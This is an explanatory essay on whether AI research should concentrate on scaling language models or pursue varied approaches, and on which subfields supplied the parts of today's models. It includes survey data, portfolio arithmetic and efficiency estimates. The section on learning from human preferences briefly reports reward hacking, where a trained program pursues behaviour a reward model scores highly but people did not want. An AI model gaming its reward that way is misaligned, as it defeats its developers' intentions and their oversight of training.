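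Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He thinks that their basic weakness is that they generalise much worse than people, and that fixing this will take new ideas. Testing such ideas need not take much computing power. His team trained AlexNet on two GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers use for training. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, and he guessed that those would equal about two of today's.

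Patel made the good objection that the transformer became the standard design gradually, as researchers gained confidence in it by testing it at larger and larger scales. If SSI has 50 ideas, Patel asked, how will it find the next transformer among them without a large laboratory's computing power? Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

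Sutskever answered that the big companies use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many work streams and types of data, so that "it becomes fragmented". He is making Brockman's argument about branches, even though he wants more variety. The two positions are compatible if each laboratory concentrates its work and the variety is across the field. Twenty laboratories that each pursue a different idea make up a broad field, even though each is narrow. Sutskever objects to laboratories all pursuing the same idea. He reasoned similarly about people when Patel asked what a company would gain from many copies of Sutskever. He expected diminishing returns, since "you want people who think differently".

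However, his examples of breakthroughs that took little compute are all successes. AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they kept working at scale. Many other ideas presumably looked good on a few GPUs and then failed on thousands, and a field that tries more ideas has to spend more compute on such failures. Without a count of them, nobody can say how much compute an age of research would need.

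### Work that language models may have displaced

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, made a stronger complaint in June 2024, also in an interview with Patel. He expected further scaling of deep learning to keep bringing benefits but never lead to AGI, because he thought language models mostly reapply patterns stored in memory. As an example, he said models could solve a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by three or five places, which are common shifts online, but not one that shifts them by nine.

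Chollet has also argued that OpenAI slowed progress toward AGI by drawing attention and talent into language models and by prompting the leading laboratories to publish less openly. Researchers produce fewer new ideas when they abandon other approaches, and secrecy keeps others from using the ideas that do emerge, so several companies may pay to discover the same thing. Sutskever gave a small example of this secrecy in his interview when he was asked how a model might learn as efficiently as a person. He said he had many opinions about it but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

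Chollet named a result that would change his mind. When Patel asked whether the field would be on track for AGI if a model scored 80% on ARC, he said, "Quite possibly, yes," though he wanted the model to have had no training that tried to anticipate the test. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the later ARC-AGI-3 has since come close to perfect. It is hard to check whether Astra's training met his condition, but the result goes far beyond what he thought such models could do, and it makes the turn to language models look much less like a mistake. No score can show, however, whether another approach would have got this far sooner with the same money.

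Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and left Meta to found AMI, still thinks the field chose the wrong approach. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues that a four-year-old learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI is developing world models, which predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions.

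The comparison is a good reason to doubt that text alone is enough for a household robot, but a weaker reason to think that video would supply what is missing. Sutskever recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He suggested that evolution may have provided much of human vision in advance. If so, a model could be trained on everything a child sees and still lack what the child was born with.

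LeCun also argues for a different research direction rather than for breadth itself. AMI's existence makes the field broader, but the company is focused, and if everyone followed LeCun's advice, the field would be concentrated again, on world models.

David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues for breadth itself. Deep learning "crowds everything else out", he told the science writer Bennie Mols in 2023, and he wanted to "let a thousand AIs bloom". He thought public funders should support the work that companies don't want to pay for. He also thought deep learning does well when people can both measure what matters and define success. In driving, people often can't define success, because what counts as safe depends on the weather, local habits and whatever has just happened on the road.

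Some of Danks's examples are out of date. He described deep learning as poor at symbolic reasoning and planning, and ChatGPT as bad at drawing logical conclusions, but AI has since proved several famous conjectures. These proofs do less to undermine his two conditions, because mathematics meets both unusually well. A proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. The breakthroughs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about how AI will do at work where people disagree over what a good result would be.

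Danks is also one of nine co-authors of a white paper that appeals to the history of the field. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, point out that symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each had a period of dominance. Each produced valuable applications, and each gave way to an approach that built on it. They expect today's deep networks to do the same and describe six possible successors:

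- neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic
- neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware modelled on nerve cells
- embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in a physical environment or a realistic simulation
- multi-agent AI, in which specialised programs cooperate
- human-centred AI, which aims to complement people and to understand social situations
- quantum AI, which uses quantum computers

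Jensen and colleagues chose these because they are possible, whether or not they are likely. They advise continuing to use the current approach while also paying for exploration of others, as US federal funders did long before anyone could tell which alternative would succeed. They write that supporters of a new approach naturally talk about what it can do, and that its limits only become clear later.

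Three past replacements are a small sample, and we can't tell from them when the next one will come. A supposed successor may also add to the current approach rather than replace it. For instance, a team of specialised agents can consist of language models that a developer has trained for different roles. David Jensen, the white paper's lead author, went further in comments to its publisher, the Computing Community Consortium (2025), saying that every advance in AI had come from exploring ideas outside the dominant paradigm. This is too strong, because nearly all of the enormous improvement in models between 2020 and 2026 took place within deep learning.

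### How a field can lock itself in

Economists have a reason to expect too little variety in research even when every researcher behaves sensibly. A method becomes more attractive as more people use it, which is a form of the path dependence that worries Fishman and Hancox-Li. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* applies this idea to deep learning, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that chance differences in early adoption can tip a market toward one technology whatever its quality. Its example is the GPU, a chip designed for computer-game graphics that happened to suit neural networks. Without GPUs, another technique might have prevailed.

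A toy example shows how this can keep researchers on a worse method. Suppose method A is worth 10 points to a researcher and method B is worth 12, and each method's value rises by 0.1 points for every person already using it. Thirty people use A and nobody uses B. A newcomer compares 10 + 3 = 13 with 12 and picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person. Once 100 people use A, it is worth 20 to each of them. They would each get 22 if they all moved to B, but anyone who moved alone would get only 12.

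Incentives can add to the problem. The OECD essay cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that innovators have little reason to develop an alternative to the dominant technology, and Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, who argue that innovators may choose quick returns over work they know would be more valuable later. A team that wants to top a benchmark this year will usually try to improve the leading method. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) concludes that different lines of AI research may be worth preserving until people know more about their merits and dangers.

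The argument's weak point is that the toy example assumes method B is better. In real research nobody knows how good a neglected approach would become, and the dominant one may simply be the best. The OECD essay acknowledges that concentration might just be saving researchers from dead ends, and that the evidence for its more worried view is incomplete.

AI has also overcome this kind of lock-in before. Neural networks were a minority interest until AlexNet in 2012, and then overtook methods that had more users and better tools. The succession of approaches that Jensen and colleagues describe is evidence that lock-in is seldom permanent. Competition can help, since a company that can't beat the leaders at their own method has a reason to try another. Danks told entrepreneurs to stay well away from deep learning for this reason. But investments in chips and data centres are now far larger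 than in 2012, so the next change of method may be slower and more expensive.

### A portfolio with numbers

The OECD essay also draws on portfolio theory, which explains how investors reduce risk by holding different assets. Whether the comparison works depends on a few quantities, which an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a funder can support three independent projects, each with a 30% chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance of at least one success is about 66%. Giving all the money to one project would be the better choice only if tripling that project's budget raised its chance of a breakthrough from 30% to more than about 66%.

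If triple funding raises the single project's chance of success from 30% to 50%, the best choice depends on how likely it is that at least one of the three smaller projects succeeds.

| The three smaller projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 66% | Three projects |
| 30% each, but half the time they all succeed or fail together | 48% | One project |
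| 30% each, and they always succeed or fail together | 30% | One project |
| Independent, but a third of the money leaves each with only 10% | 27% | One project |

Projects that share an ingredient are likely to succeed or fail together. Three laboratories that train similar transformers on the same internet text do not count as three independent attempts. Sutskever told Patel that pretrained models are so alike because companies train them on the same data. A funder who wants the 66% has to find projects that would fail for different reasons, which is harder than finding any three projects.

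When several projects rely on the same assumption, concentrating research in one large project doesn't always help, because the large project may rely on it too. If the assumption has a 40% chance of being true, any project that needs it has at most a 40% chance of success, whatever its budget.

The last line of the table covers minimum cost. If a convincing experiment needs a $300 million training run, a laboratory that splits $300 million among three projects can't run it, and each project's chance of success may fall to zero. Brockman and Sutskever seem to differ mainly on this point. Brockman runs a company that trains and serves very large models, and he sees each extra branch as a huge expense. Sutskever is thinking of the stage when two GPUs were enough for AlexNet. Both can be right about their own stage of research, in which case it would make sense to run many small experiments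 and then a few large ones.

The illustration also counts every success as equally valuable, though two successes may be worth more than twice as much as one if somebody can combine them. The OECD essay cites AlphaGo, which combined different methods, and argues that a less varied field has fewer ideas to combine. But a funder who already has a working method may gain more by improving it than by finding a second one.

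### Hassabis and the attempt to do both

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 conversation with Kantrowitz that his company could pursue both scaling and entirely new ideas "with maximum force" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He thought AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. In continual learning, a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its developers have finished training it.

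This puts Hassabis fairly close to Brockman. Hassabis is sure that large foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots, will be a key component of AGI, and he rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He is unsure only whether they will be the whole system. He also believes world models will be essential, but he wants to combine video, images and text in one model, whereas LeCun would start from a different design.

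Scaling and the search for new ideas compete for the same chips, so both can't literally get "maximum force". Google can afford a wider range of work than most companies, and Hassabis called the depth of its research staff an advantage. A laboratory with a tenth of the budget might have to choose between them. Hassabis also counts innovation as part of scaling, which blurs his distinction between scaling and new ideas. Most research programmes fall somewhere between applying an existing method at a larger scale and replacing it.

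His list of missing abilities at least offers a way to test the disagreement. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. If later GPT models learn continually through more of the familiar training, that will support Brockman's confidence in a single line. If the solution comes from a design developed outside that line, Hassabis will have the better case for having kept other research going.

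### Disagreement about the goal

All of these arguments assume that AGI should be the field's goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* rejects that assumption and proposes that researchers pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. If the community wants one unifying goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings.

On this view, Brockman's aligned vectors are a problem even if they point the right way for OpenAI, because other people have different goals. A cheap hearing aid that separates voices in a noisy room could fully meet its users' needs and contribute nothing to AGI. The OECD essay makes a related point about methods. Advertising companies have plenty of user data for deep learning, but schools have much less, and doctors may need to inspect the reasons behind a decision. A single dominant method could serve some of these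 groups poorly.

This is a good argument for breadth in AI research as a whole, but it does not show that breadth leads to general-purpose AI. A funder could fully accept it and still think that concentrating research is the quickest route to a general-purpose system.

### What AI researchers thought in March 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, tried to find out what researchers in general believe. In March 2025 it published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, chaired by its president, Francesca Rossi (AAAI, 2025). The report has 17 chapters, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). One is about the diversity of research approaches, so the panel treated diversity as a separate subject from AGI.

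The panel also surveyed the society's community and received 475 responses. In the best-known result, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Panel member Stuart Russell called the vast investments in scaling misplaced, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

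Other answers suggest support for mixing approaches. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require a system to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it works with explicit rules and logic. In the same group, 77% rated integrating learning and reasoning methods as very important. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, when given a choice, 77% preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

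The 76% may not represent the view of the whole profession. Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and only 19% worked in corporate research. Academics rarely have the computing power to train frontier models, so they have seen less of what scaling can do, and they have more to gain if other approaches matter. People in companies have the opposite incentive.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% (about 170 people) those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, where the AAAI report warns of self-selection. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, and they may differ from other respondents.

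The question's wording was also ambiguous. Reasoning models already existed in March 2025, so one respondent could have counted reinforcement learning on hard problems as a current approach while another took "scaling" to mean only larger pretraining runs. The question also didn't ask about breadth, and a respondent could doubt that scaling was enough but still believe that the field needed just one new idea, which everyone should pursue together.

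The survey shows that the heavy spending on scaling did not rest on a consensus among researchers, but it can't establish who is right. Events over the following 20 months fit the minority's view better. Direct descendants of the early 2025 models proved famous conjectures and mastered unfamiliar games. The expectation about symbolic methods looks particularly doubtful, although some of the new proofs came with versions for Lean, which is a symbolic program. It also isn't obvious how to calculate what percentage of such a system is symbolic.

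The 76% could still be right about AGI. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as AGI, and during those months developers changed their training methods and harnesses as well as the scale of their models.

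## Where the parts of today's models came from

Today's general-purpose models are usually transformers, a network design that came from machine translation. Each layer of a transformer includes a component borrowed from image recognition. Developers refine these models with training methods that researchers first tried on video games and simulated robots. This history is the most concrete evidence that ideas from one subfield get used in others, but it doesn't by itself show how much that mattered.

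### Residual connections

By 2015 vision researchers knew that deeper networks could do better, but past a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of new images, and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so memorisation couldn't explain the result. This was puzzling, because the deeper network could have matched the smaller one if its 16 extra layers had passed their input along unchanged.

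He and colleagues added the input of each small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers, x, to what those layers compute, F(x). The layers then only have to learn a correction, and where the input needs none, training can push F(x) toward zero. Residual connections reduced the error of a 34-layer network to 25.03% without adding weights, and they made a 152-layer network practical. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft Research expected the method to help outside vision.

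Two years later, "Attention Is All You Need" put a residual connection around each of the transformer's main components. The addition stayed the same, but x was now a list of 512 numbers representing a word instead of the grid of image features used in vision networks.

### Attention and the transformer

The neural translation systems of 2014 compressed a sentence into one list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list. A sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same space as one of five, and quality fell sharply with length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every source word and let the network consult all of them each time it wrote a new word. For output word i, the network gives each source word j a score e_ij, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted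 sum of the lists h_j:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σₖ exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σⱼ α_ij h_j

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. This procedure, called attention, helped the system translate "European Economic Area" into French, where the word order differs, by matching "zone" with "Area" at the end of the English phrase. On a set of English–French test sentences, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, from 17.82 to 26.75.

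Bahdanau and colleagues warned that having to compute a weight for every pair of words might limit the use of attention beyond translation, although this takes little computation when sentences have 15 to 40 words.

Their network was still recurrent, meaning that it read one word after another, so it couldn't process the words of a sentence in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their transformer, every word attends to every other word at once:

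Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called its query, key and value. It compares a word's query with the keys of all the words to get scores, which softmax turns into weights, as shown above. The output is the weighted sum of the values. Dividing the scores by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key, keeps them from becoming so large that learning stalls. The larger version of the transformer scored 28.4 on English–German translation after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs, over 2 points above the best earlier system.

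The English–German translation system was trained on about 4.5 million pairs of matching sentences, whereas a general language model that predicts the next word can learn from almost any text. Developers of GPT-style models dropped the half of the transformer that processes the source sentence and kept the half that generates text.

The amount of computation that worried Bahdanau and colleagues then became a problem, since doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of word pairs. According to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, memory demands made long inputs impractical until a modification of attention in 2019. That modification lowered quality, and later ones recovered most of the loss. People who worked on language models made these changes, so the borrowed idea needed years of specialised work within language modelling.

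### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy-gradient method trains a network, called the policy, that assigns a probability to each action. The program tries actions according to these probabilities. Training then makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. Choosing how far to adjust is difficult because one large change can ruin the policy. For example, a simulated robot that starts falling over immediately will gather little useful experience about walking.

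*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limited how much the policy could change in one step, which worked well on simulated walking and hopping robots but was complicated to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simpler way at OpenAI. Their method, PPO, maximises the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function cuts r off at the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a good action that used to have a probability of 10% earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%, so training has no reason to push it higher in that step.

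Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring random behaviour as 0 and the best result in the comparison as 1. PPO averaged 0.82, while the same method without the limit averaged −0.39. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average over the whole of training in 30, but a rival method called ACER had the best scores at the end of training in 28. PPO's simplicity was also a large part of its appeal.

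In a language model, an action is the choice of the next word or piece of a word, and the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. The simulated robots began with random movements, but a pretrained language model already writes fluent text, so it has much less to learn from scratch through reinforcement learning.

Value functions have carried over less successfully. PPO usually trains one to estimate, partway through a task, how well the task will turn out. Sutskever told Patel in their 2025 interview that value functions no longer play a prominent role, though he expects them to become useful again. GRPO, the PPO variant used to train DeepSeek-R1, does not use one.

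### Learning from human preferences

Some goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers clip A to clip B is

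P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

where R is the reward that the model gives each clip. Rewards of 2 and 1 correspond to a 73% chance of preferring A. Reinforcement learning then trains the program to earn a high predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, needed human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

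Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of people playing to the human preferences used for training. Their program never saw the game's score, but it beat an imitation-only program in seven of nine games and became superhuman in two. They also ran into reward hacking, in which a program finds behaviour that the reward model rates highly but people didn't want.

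OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. People compared two summaries of the same post in work published in 2020, and answers from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2022, so they were now judging whole pieces of writing instead of short clips. OpenAI also added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which makes some kinds of reward hacking harder. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

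This is probably the clearest case of a technique that moved from games and robots into everyday products. It spread through people as much as through papers. Christiano worked on the Atari experiments, the summarization work and InstructGPT, while Alec Radford co-invented PPO and led the first GPT paper. OpenAI did both reinforcement learning and language research, which must have made the exchange easier.

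### Search and self-play

Go has far too many possible games for a computer to examine them all, and it is hard to write down what makes a position good. DeepMind trained networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, and a search procedure used them to look ahead. In self-play, the program plays against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone. Search found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, the network learned to choose those moves, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

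Self-play is much older. Arthur Samuel used it for a checkers program at IBM in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro used it for backgammon around 1990, also at IBM.

AlphaGo's techniques carry over only partly to language models, because tasks such as writing a cover letter have no unambiguous winner, as Go does. Mathematics is a better fit, because a proof checker can verify the result. In a post that daily.dev's *AlphaGo at 10* summarises, Hassabis connects AlphaGo's techniques to AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and to the Deep Think version of Gemini, though he has a stake in making that connection. The link to ordinary reasoning models is looser. They learn from trial and reward, as AlphaGo did, but usually without an opponent or a search tree, and DeepSeek reported that tree search did not work well when it developed R1.

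### From language to images and control

Techniques also moved out of language research. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google presented the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square like a word. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 such squares. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the model did somewhat worse than comparable residual networks, whose design builds in more assumptions about images. With up to 300 million training pictures, it did as well or better. The transformer's residual connections had originally come from vision research.

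OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. One network converts pictures into lists of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes these lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for the others. CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It matched the accuracy of a well-known residual network on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Vision models could now learn from ordinary captions instead of a fixed list of labels.

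Researchers at Berkeley, Facebook and Google treated control as a language problem in the Decision Transformer (2021). They wrote recorded games and simulated robot movements as sequences of the reward still to come, the current situation and the action, and trained a transformer to predict the next action. To get good behaviour, a user asks for a high reward at the start. This kind of training can only use recorded experience, but it let robotics researchers use the tools of language modelling, which they later did to build multi-task robot models.

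| Technique | Original problem and laboratory | Year | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Translation; Montréal and Jacobs University Bremen | 2014 | Core operation of transformers |
| Residual connections | Image recognition; Microsoft | 2015 | Nearly all deep transformers |
| Networks with search and self-play | Go; DeepMind | 2016–17 | Theorem proving and games |
| Transformer | Translation; Google | 2017 | Standard design for language models |
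| PPO | Simulated robots and Atari; OpenAI | 2017 | Reinforcement learning on language models, often modified |
| Deep learning from preferences | Simulated robots and Atari; OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | Training chat assistants |
| Vision Transformer | Image recognition; Google | 2020 | Image input for general-purpose models |
| CLIP | Matching pictures and text; OpenAI | 2021 | Image input, image search |
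| Sequence models for control | Atari and simulated robots; Berkeley, Facebook and Google | 2021 | Models that control robots |

Leading companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so present use is best documented for open-weight models and older systems.

### Ideas that did not travel

The table includes only techniques that succeeded, so it is subject to survivorship bias. Nine successes would be strong evidence for breadth if they came from 20 attempts to move an idea, but much weaker evidence if they came from 2,000, and nobody has counted the attempts.

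One of the failures was convolution, a staple of vision networks that was also tried in translation. ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system, scored 25.16 BLEU on English–German in the comparison by Vaswani and colleagues, slightly ahead of Google's recurrent system at 24.6. The transformer then overtook both. In a convolutional network, information needs more steps to pass between words that are further apart, whereas the transformer's attention connects any two words directly.

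Generative adversarial networks were very successful at making pictures from 2014 on. One network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Researchers tried the method on text with little success, partly because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way the colour of a pixel can.

Deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, made Atari games famous in AI. Ibarz and colleagues used it for their preference experiments, but OpenAI switched to PPO when it moved preference learning to text. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* describes another dead end, methods that try random changes to the weights and keep the best ones. These did poorly on the paper's larger problems because they need more trials as the number of weights grows.

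An idea may also fail to spread to other subfields because it arrives too early. Sutskever told Patel that people in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough computing power for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. So the list of ideas that were borrowed successfully overstates how often borrowing works, while a list of failures would include some methods that only needed faster computers.

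### Would language researchers have found them anyway?

Residual connections have the best-documented alternative, the "highway networks" that other researchers published in the same year and that He and colleagues discuss. These also let information skip layers, but through adjustable gates. The gates came from long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design for recurrent networks that uses a similar shortcut to carry information across many steps of a sequence. Bahdanau and colleagues used a closely related design in their translation system, so language researchers already had the main idea. According to He and colleagues, however, highway networks had not shown gains at depths of over 100 layers. If Microsoft's vision group had never existed, somebody would probably have simplified the gates within a year or two.

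Attention was developed at least twice. Bahdanau and colleagues, who used it for translation, credit Alex Graves with a similar approach in a 2013 program that generates handwriting. His version could only move forward through the text, which suits handwriting but not translation between languages with different word orders. That the two versions appeared so close together suggests that someone would have found the idea anyway. They can also support the case for breadth, since working on two problems gave the field two chances to find attention, and translation required a more flexible version.

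Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to language before PPO. Google's recurrent translation system used it, and Vaswani and colleagues list the result. PPO looks replaceable, because other algorithms could have limited the size of each update. It is harder to guess whether language researchers would have developed preference learning without the work on games and simulated robots. They had their own reason to try it, since summaries and chat answers also lack a simple formula for quality, but the method was easier to work out in games and simulations.

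Small delays could still add up. If the transformer had arrived a year later for lack of residual connections, GPT models would have come later too, and so would preference training on them. Delays in independent techniques would overlap instead. A delay of one to three years for the whole sequence seems plausible, but this is a guess.

### Dividing up the efficiency gains

Researchers can estimate how much each innovation improved training, usually by how much computing it saved. A method that reaches the same performance with one tenth of the computing gives a tenfold gain. By this measure, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

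Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models, removed or replaced one component at a time and measured the difference. Most refinements saved less than half of the computing. The big exception was the transformer. It needed about 8 times less computing than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest training runs of 2023:

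| Change | Estimated gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use a logarithmic scale. On that scale a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one.

Most of the measured gain came from ideas that did not cross between subfields, so this is weaker evidence for borrowed ideas than it first seems. The transformer was developed for translation, which is a language problem, and the better balance of model size and data came from studying language models. The main idea borrowed from vision is the residual connection, which is included in the transformer's 72%, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it separately. A deep transformer may be nearly impossible to train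 without it, in which case the residual connection and the rest of the transformer were both necessary and the credit cannot be divided by percentage.

The 352× figure is also a long extrapolation. The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large model of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version of the study for extending its trends across five orders of magnitude of computing. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But Droppo and Elibol found a similar difference in speech models in 2021, so the transformer's growing advantage is less likely to be a quirk of one experiment.

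*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possibility, that growing computing budgets led researchers to develop methods that work well at scale. If budgets had stayed small, researchers might have found other methods that work better on small machines. The transformer's 72% therefore partly reflects the decision to build ever larger models.

Better training data may matter even more than the design of the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest scale, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave 3.7-fold. Their earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han also think the main value of the newer recipes was to make larger training runs possible,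 which small experiments can't show. Still, most of the data gain came from better ways of collecting and filtering web text, which owed little to research on robots or board games.

Both studies concern pretraining, however, and the most important methods from games and robotics came into use after that stage. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. The existing estimates are therefore fairly good evidence that language research produced most of its own pretraining efficiency, but they provide much less evidence about later training, where other subfields probably contributed most.

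### Hassabis's claim about 90%

In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Demis Hassabis said he thought "about 90% of the modern AI industries are built on technology or discoveries" by DeepMind or Google Brain, which have since merged. Two months later, on a podcast covered in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), he instead attributed about 90% of the underlying breakthroughs to Google Brain, DeepMind or Google Research.

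The February version is easy to defend, because nearly all large language models are transformers and so nearly the whole industry builds on at least one Google discovery. The April version is about the share of discoveries, and the nine techniques in the table of origins don't support it. Three came from Google or DeepMind alone, two were joint work with other laboratories and four came from elsewhere. Even with full credit for the joint work, Google and DeepMind account for only 56%. A different selection of techniques would change the number, but residual connections, attention and PPO would be hard to leave out.

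Weighting the techniques by their effect supports Hassabis's claim much more. Google produced the transformer, and DeepMind produced the improved balance of model size and data known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two account for 88% of the efficiency gain, which is close to Hassabis's 90%. But the estimate covers only pretraining up to 2023, and the comparison gives Google all the credit for the transformer, which includes attention from Montréal and Bremen and residual connections from Microsoft.

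## What citation and topic studies show about exchange between subfields

Researchers have used databases of papers, which include unsuccessful ideas as well as successful ones, to measure how varied AI's topics are and how often papers in one subfield cite papers in another. The variety of topics stopped growing around 2017, and vision and language researchers still rarely cite each other's papers directly.

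### Putting a number on variety

Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and used their category and vocabulary to identify those about AI. Software then grouped the words in the abstracts into topics, based on which words tend to occur together. The team removed the vague topics, leaving more than 550.

They measured variety in three ways. To illustrate these, suppose a field has only three topics, with 80% of its papers on object detection, 10% on image classification and 10% on theorem proving. In a more even field, the shares would be 34%, 33% and 33%.

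Balance depends only on the shares. One measure of it is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. For the first field, this is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34. For the even field, it is 0.67.

The Rao–Stirling index also takes into account how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ (over all i ≠ j)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Klinger and colleagues based this distance on how often the topics appear in the same papers. The Weitzman measure arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the distances at which the branches join. It ignores the shares, so a topic with five papers counts as much as one with 5,000. In the example, let the two vision topics be 0.1 apart and theorem proving be 1 away from both.

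| Measure | Shares of 80/10/10 | Shares of 34/33/33 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (1 minus the sum of squares) | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Rao–Stirling | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Weitzman | 1.1 | 1.1 |

### Topic variety up to 2020

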